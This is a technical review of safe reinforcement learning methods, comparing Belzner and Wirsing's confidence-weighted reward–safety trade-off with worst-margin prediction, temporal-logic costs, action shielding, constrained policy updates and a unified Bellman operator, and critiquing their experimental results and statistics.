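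Belzner and Wirsing acknowledge that carrying the counts over has a drawback. The record comes from earlier policies, and the current policy depends on the record, so they advise interpreting the confidence during training with care. Suppose half of the first 1,000 episodes have a violation and the learner then becomes perfectly safe. With a required rate of 0.9, it needs about 4,500 more episodes before return gets any weight again. The record also includes episodes from the randomly altered copies, which may be more or less safe than the policy they came from.

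### Checking a finished policy

These problems don't affect the separate check, in which the policy stays fixed. The program updates c after each test episode, accepts the policy once c reaches 98%, and rejects it once c falls to 2%. In the experiments, Belzner and Wirsing ran this check after every 1,000 training episodes, with at most 1,000 test episodes each time.

The 98% is meant to keep the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections to 2% each, but the printed procedure doesn't achieve this for every policy. With a required rate of 0.9, a violation in the first episode gives c = 0.1² = 1%, and the program immediately rejects the policy. A policy that is clean in 95% of episodes would be wrongly rejected this way in 5% of checks.

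The cause is the starting assumption that all values of p are equally plausible, which gives a rate above 0.9 only a 10% chance before the first episode. The 2% is correct for a large group of policies whose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, meaning that at most 2% of those the program rejects are good enough. The true rates of trained policies are not spread evenly. Running a fixed number of episodes before deciding would largely solve the problem. For example, with 1,000 episodes and a required rate of 0.85, a policy would pass if at least 874 episodes were clean.

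### The particle and the obstacle

Belzner and Wirsing tested the method on the particle problem and on the five-by-five grid, and repeated each experiment five times.

| | Particle | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Required rate of acceptable episodes | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Collisions allowed per episode | 1 or 4 | 1 or 4 |
| Transitions per episode | 50 | up to 50 |
| Training episodes | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Untrained policy | probably acceptable | probably not acceptable |

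In the particle problem, reward and safety conflict because the agent is penalized at every step by its distance from the particle but must not come closer than 0.1. The agent learned to follow closely, and the share of acceptable episodes settled just above 0.85, so it had almost as many unacceptable episodes as the limit allowed. Returns were lower when the limit on collisions was stricter, and unacceptable episodes had higher returns than acceptable ones.

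The confidence from the training record mostly stayed above 98%. The checks on fixed policies were less reassuring: confidence rose over the course of training, but the learner still sometimes produced a policy that broke the requirement. A designer should therefore keep a policy that has passed the check, instead of simply taking the last one. (Belzner and Wirsing also write that the unacceptable episodes kept collisions "well below the requirement", which can't be literally true, because an episode is unacceptable only if it exceeds the limit.)

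On the grid, the robot easily exceeded the required rate of 0.9. The fastest way home also leaves the least time for collisions, so pursuing reward also favors safety. The experiment shows that the method can recover from an unsafe start, but it provides little evidence of how the method handles conflicts between the two. Early in training, the confidence from the record was lower than the confidence from the separate checks, as expected when old failures stay in the count.

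The grid's condition mistakenly names the target instead of the obstacle, a misprint that would be hard to detect from the results. As printed, φ fails only if the robot is on the target after more collisions than the limit allows. If the robot reaches the target, the printed and intended conditions agree on whether the episode was acceptable. They differ only when time runs out first. Under the printed condition, a robot that had collided ten times could then avoid the penalty by never reaching the target.

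Neither experiment tested the strict requirement of no collisions at all, since even an acceptable episode could contain at least one.

### Confidence or plain frequency?

Belzner and Wirsing also compared their rule with a simpler one, which uses the observed share f of acceptable episodes instead of the confidence:

λ = max(0, f − r) / (1 − r).

Across 12 repetitions of this comparison on the particle problem, with one collision allowed, the simpler rule made the agent safer than necessary and gave lower returns.

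The formulas may explain this result. Suppose 86% of 10,000 episodes were acceptable and the required rate is 0.85. The confidence that the requirement is met is then about 99.8%, and the confidence rule sets λ to 0.88, so return dominates. The frequency rule sets λ to only 0.07, which makes the relative weight on cost 100 times as large. Under that rule, return and cost count equally only once 92.5% of episodes are acceptable. More episodes at the same 86% rate would raise λ under the confidence rule but not under the frequency rule.

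The experiment therefore changes both the treatment of uncertainty and how steeply λ rises once the required rate is exceeded. A frequency rule with a steeper slope might do as well once there is plenty of data. The frequency rule may also be noisier, because if f comes from a single round of 20 episodes, as the printed formula suggests, each additional acceptable episode above the required rate raises λ by a third.

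Belzner and Wirsing have no proof that their algorithm converges. They also point out that it has no natural stopping point, because a designer can check whether a policy is safe enough but usually can't tell whether its return is the best possible.

### Five other ways to train

Researchers proposed several alternatives in 2025 and 2026. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) predicts the worst moment of a run instead of a total cost. Zhang and colleagues still add up costs, but derive them from temporal-logic monitors. Goodall and Belardinelli replace risky actions before the agent takes them, and Mestres and colleagues correct the direction of each policy update. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) merges safety and reward into one value.

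Their results are hard to compare with one another, because the researchers measured safety at different times and in different units.

| Method | When safety was measured | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-moment prediction | after training | share of episodes that complete the task and are never unsafe |
| Temporal-logic costs | not stated | collision or wall-hit rate; for driving, also average cost |
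| Replacing actions, small problems | last 100 training episodes | share of clean episodes |
| Replacing actions, image-based problems | during training | violation rate |
| Corrected updates | throughout training | share of episodes with a violation |
| Merged value | after training | violations |

### Predicting the worst moment

Manganaris and colleagues give each state a safety margin, positive if the state is safe and negative if not. A neural network learns to predict the smallest margin the agent will meet from now on. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward among those whose predicted minimum is positive. They argue that a sum of future costs is unnecessarily hard to learn, since the agent only needs to know whether it will reach an unsafe state.

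They tested this by training the same algorithm with a discounted sum of costs instead of the minimum. They tried four limits on the sum, from 0 to 60, and kept the best. On tasks with safety requirements, the average success rate was 75.4% with the minimum and 4.6% with the sum. The average reward, which counts the steps spent near the final goal in a 1,000-step episode, was 546 with the minimum and 8 with the sum.

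This is strong evidence that the sum worked badly in this algorithm, but not that it led to more collisions. An episode succeeds only if the robot completes the task and is never unsafe, so a robot that stood still in a safe place would also fail. The very low reward shows only that the robots rarely stayed at the goal.

The main comparison used three simulated robots, with five training runs of five million steps each and 16 test episodes per run. One competing method subtracts 1,000 for every unsafe step, and another ends the episode at the first violation. On the task "reach the goal and always avoid the marked region", the success rates were:

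| Robot | Worst-moment prediction | Penalty of 1,000 | Ending the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Four-legged robot | 85% | 8.8% | 3.8% |

The penalty method had succeeded in at least 76% of episodes on the tasks without a forbidden region, so adding the region made a large difference. The method that ends episodes did poorly on most tasks even without a forbidden region, so its results show little about safety.

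Averages over five training runs can hide very uneven results. On a task where the point mass had to avoid a region until it reached its first goal, the average success rate was 60%, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points. These figures are possible only if three runs succeeded in every test episode and two never succeeded.

The method also has a weakness when outcomes are random, because it predicts each run's smallest margin averaged over all possible runs. Suppose that after some action the smallest margin is 0.6 in half the runs and −0.2 in the other half. The average is 0.2, so the agent may take the action, although half the runs will be unsafe. As with negative costs, good outcomes offset bad ones, though this doesn't happen in a deterministic simulator.

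Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm in a storage cabinet. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated test episodes, and they then ran it on a real arm. By Belzner and Wirsing's formula, 16 successes in 16 episodes give 98% confidence only that the success rate is at least 0.79.

### Temporal-logic costs in a driving simulator

Zhang and colleagues trained PPO with summed costs from their monitors and adjusted the multiplier during training. They tested two versions in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three training runs for each method.

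| Method | Collision rate | Number of collisions | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.262 | 8.0 | 0.013 |
| PPO with an ordinary cost limit | 0.233 | 103.0 | 0.077 |
| Temporal-logic costs, limit 0.02 | 0.143 | 154.3 | 0.077 |
| Temporal-logic costs, limit 0.1 | 0.170 | 10.0 | 0.236 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the collision rate fell by 45%, from 0.262 to 0.143. But each method was trained only three times, and the spread between runs was about 0.11 for both, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

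The number of collisions moved in the opposite direction, rising from 8 to 154. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar number, 164, as a sign of reckless driving by a competing method. They define violation rates as violations divided by steps, but plain PPO's 8 collisions and episode length of 4,030 would give a rate of 0.002, not 0.262. The two columns must measure different things, and it is unclear which is closer to "never collide". The version with the limit of 0.1 looks better overall, with few collisions and the best progress, though every method completed less than a quarter of the route on average.

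Further tests also suggest that the results are noisy. Cost limits of 0.001, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 gave collision rates of 0.229, 0.143, 0.273, 0.170 and 0.395. The rates did not rise steadily as the limit was relaxed, as they should if the limit controlled safety reliably. The stricter main version had an average cost of 0.25, more than ten times its limit, assuming both numbers are on the same scale.

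In the other test environment, a robot moves between coloured zones and has to avoid the walls. It hit a wall in 3.7% of cases with plain PPO, and in 4.3% and 4.7% with the two temporal-logic versions, so the costs did not reduce collisions. The final multipliers were only 0.0048 and 0.0018. Unless the costs were very large, they can't have influenced the policy much by then.

Zhang and colleagues argue that counting wall hits doesn't capture the main benefit of their versions, since the ordinary cost limit gave a higher reward but a temporal-logic cost of 56.98. But their results table for this environment lists no temporal-logic costs, so it is hard to judge how much better their versions were.

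### Replacing risky actions

Goodall and Belardinelli wrote a program that replaces the agent's proposed action with a backup action if the estimated risk is too high. They compared it with several learners that use penalties or cost limits, with ten training runs for each. One uses a fixed penalty, and another, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts its multiplier during training. Each entry below gives the share of clean episodes, then the average return.

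| Task and required share | Fixed penalty | PPO-Lagrangian | Replaced actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, 0.96 | 0.975; −22.3 | 0.990; −25.0 | 0.961; −21.7 |
| Bridge crossing, 0.95 | 0.998; 0.998 | 0.959; 0 | 0.998; 0.998 |
| Second bridge, 0.99 | 0.985; 0.41 | 0.979; 0.69 | 0.995; 0.67 |
| Pacman, 0.99 | 0.883; 0.93 | 0.891; 0.98 | 0.894; 0.91 |

In media streaming, the agent must go 40 steps without letting a data buffer run empty, and it loses 1 point of reward each time it uses the fast setting. Replacing actions gave the best return of the three methods and came closest to the required share, so it gave up the least reward for safety beyond the requirement. On the first bridge, the fixed penalty did as well as replacing actions, while PPO-Lagrangian met the requirement but never reached the goal.

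The second bridge shows that preventing a few more violations can greatly reduce the return. An ordinary learner with no safety mechanism already avoided violations in 98.6% of episodes and had a return of 0.986. Replacing actions raised the share of episodes without violations to 99.5%, but the average return fell to 0.67 and varied widely between training runs.

All three methods in the table miss the requirement in Pacman by a wide margin. The fixed penalty may miss it because its weight is too low. The food is worth 1 and the penalty weight is 10, so a plan that collects the food is worthwhile if its risk is below roughly 10%. The learner's failure rate was 11.7%. To enforce a limit of 1%, the weight would have to be nearer 100.

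Replacing actions did no better in Pacman when the program had to learn the risks by trial and error. When it first estimated the transition probabilities, the share of clean episodes rose to 0.984, but the return fell to 0.06. Only the version given the true probabilities met the requirement, with a clean share of 0.997 and a return of 0.995, so the difficulty in this game was evidently estimating the risk rather than acting on it.

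The cost limits in these comparisons are not quite equivalent to the required shares. PPO-Lagrangian limits an expected discounted cost, with a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99, so it can meet its limit and still have too many episodes with a late violation. The required share for a larger grid with bombs is also unclear, because it is 0.99 in the results table but 0.975 in the task description. Every method in the table fails the plain "avoid the bombs" requirement at 0.99, but replacing actions passes at 0.975 with a share of 0.980, as do two of the cost-limit methods, with 0.978 and 0.975.

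Goodall and Belardinelli also tested how sensitive the learners were to changes in the cost function by adding small extra costs for moving closer to a violation in the monitor automaton. One way of calculating these costs made the fixed-penalty learner collapse to a safe policy that earned no reward, while another improved both its safety and its return. The method that replaces actions was less sensitive, although the first calculation also made its training somewhat unstable.

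### The comparison with ProbShield

ProbShield also restricts the agent's actions, but it lets the agent choose how to divide the permitted risk among the possible next states. Goodall and Belardinelli compared it with their own method, giving both the transition probabilities. Again, the clean share comes first and the return second.

| Task and required share | Replaced actions | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|
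| Media streaming, 0.96 | 0.951; −21.4 | 0.990; −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing, 0.95 | 1.000; 1.000 | 0.978; 0.933 |
| Bomb grid with a deadline, 0.99 | 0.997; 26.3 | 0.985; 19.0 |
| Pacman, 0.99 | 0.997; 0.995 | 0.993; 0.966 |

Replacing actions gave a higher return than ProbShield in all four tasks. Each method fell slightly short of the required share once, by no more than the sampling error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference in returns to ProbShield's larger set of possible actions, which makes learning harder.

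ProbShield's lower return in media streaming may have a simpler explanation. The settings list a permitted risk of 0.01 for ProbShield, with no exceptions for particular tasks. If that value applied throughout, ProbShield had to keep 99% of media streaming episodes clean, while its competitor needed only 96%. Its clean share of 0.990 fits this, and so does its lower return, since extra safety in that task means using the fast setting more often. In the bomb grid and Pacman, both methods had to keep 99% of episodes clean, so those tasks give a fairer comparison.

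Safety checks can also slow the program down. In Pacman, the version with known probabilities ran at about 2,600 steps per second. Estimating the probabilities and checking each action against 10,000 simulated runs reduced this to 27.

### Replacing actions from screen images

Goodall and Belardinelli combined their method with DreamerV3, a learner that builds a model of its environment from images, for the Atari game Seaquest. The requirements were the surfacing rules and the 30-step deadline. Each method had five training runs.

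| Method | Score, surfacing rules | Violations per 10,000 | Score, deadline | Violations per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 alone | 2,440 | 5.3 | 2,440 | 17.9 |
| DreamerV3 with an adjusted penalty | 706 | 9.8 | 580 | 1.9 |
| DreamerV3 with replaced actions | 3,140 | 4.4 | 2,700 | 2.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 506 | 25.6 | 80 | 16.8 |

The surfacing rules largely describe good play, so even the learner without a safety mechanism rarely broke them. The deadline is a better test. On that requirement, the adjusted penalty had the fewest violations of the four but lowered the score by three-quarters. Replacing actions kept violations almost as low without lowering the score. An older method that also replaces actions had slightly fewer violations than Goodall and Belardinelli's on both requirements, but somewhat lower scores.

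These rates are low, but "always" allows no violations. If the rates are per step, games lasting the maximum 27,000 steps would average about 12 violations of the surfacing rules each, even with replaced actions.

In Safety Gym, where a simulated vehicle has to reach goals without entering hazardous areas, replacing actions cut the violation rate on the easiest task from 0.056 to 0.005 but also lowered the return from 22.2 to 17.3. The lower violation rate still means about five unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. The formal guarantee doesn't ensure a safe episode either, because the program allowed a risk of 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps.

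One of the formulas in this test contains a mistake. For a task with both hazards and fragile vases, it forbids only being in a hazard and touching a vase at the same time, so it allows either one alone. The learner with no safety mechanism had a violation rate of 0.188 on this task, more than three times its rate on the easier task, so the program probably penalized either kind of contact.

### A humanoid and a drone

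Mestres and colleagues set a limit on the expected cost instead of subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. At each update, their program estimates which change to the policy would improve the reward fastest, then finds the closest change that should keep the cost within the limit. The policy can change more freely when its expected cost is further below the limit.

A simulated humanoid robot was trained to walk, squat and crawl in ten-second episodes. When walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres above the ground, stay nearly upright and keep its weight over its feet. Its base had to be at least 0.4 metres above the ground when squatting and at most 0.2 metres when crawling. For a drone, φ required it to stay clear of obstacles and inside an arena while it flew to a series of targets.

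They measure safety by the share of episodes with at least one violation, which corresponds directly to □φ, over five training runs. They plot this share throughout training, so unsafe behavior early on is visible even if the final policy is safe. In all four tasks, their method had a lower share of episodes with violations than PPO without a cost limit. Its rewards were similar to PPO's for walking and for the drone.

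For squatting, Mestres and colleagues also compared their method with others that account for safety. It was safer and performed better than constrained policy optimisation, which limits expected cost in another way, and was safer than PPO-Lagrangian with very similar performance. But plain PPO with a penalty in the reward did about as well when the penalty weight was right, so the main advantage of the new method is that the designer doesn't have to find that weight. They note that the right weight varies a lot between tasks, and that raising the penalties for the drone made training unstable.

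The finished policies also worked on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training. The theory doesn't fully explain this success, because the experiments don't meet some of its conditions. One condition sets a minimum number of episodes per update, which grows with the number of parameters in the policy. For a network with 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates of at most 1 per parameter, an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the minimum would be about 350 million episodes.

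### One value for safety and reward

Rao and colleagues also learn the worst future safety margin, but use it to cap the value of the task. Leaving discounting aside, an action's joint value is the smaller of its expected task return and its worst future margin. If the margin is negative, no amount of reward can make the joint value positive. The program updates the safety estimate quickly and the joint value slowly, so each can adjust to the other.

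This removes the penalty weight, but the scale of the margin still matters, as three made-up actions show.

| Action | Task return | Worst margin | Joint value | Joint value, margin × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −200 |
| B | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |

The agent avoids the unsafe action A on either scale. With the original margins it chooses B, which is slightly safer than C but brings less reward. With the margins multiplied by 1,000, it chooses C, the best safe action. Rao and colleagues include this scaling in their definition of the margin. A poorly chosen scale reduces the reward but doesn't make an unsafe action look safe, which is a clear improvement on a penalty that is too small.

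Their safety estimate also averages over random outcomes, so good outcomes can offset bad ones. They partly address this by training against an adversary that chooses the worst disturbance at each step.

Rao and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks from Gymnasium and Safety Gymnasium, again with adversarial disturbances, and report "near-zero safety violations at test time". This result doesn't count violations during training. The number of test episodes also limits how close to "always" such a result can come. By Belzner and Wirsing's formula, even 1,000 episodes without a violation support a safety rate of only 0.996 with 98% confidence.
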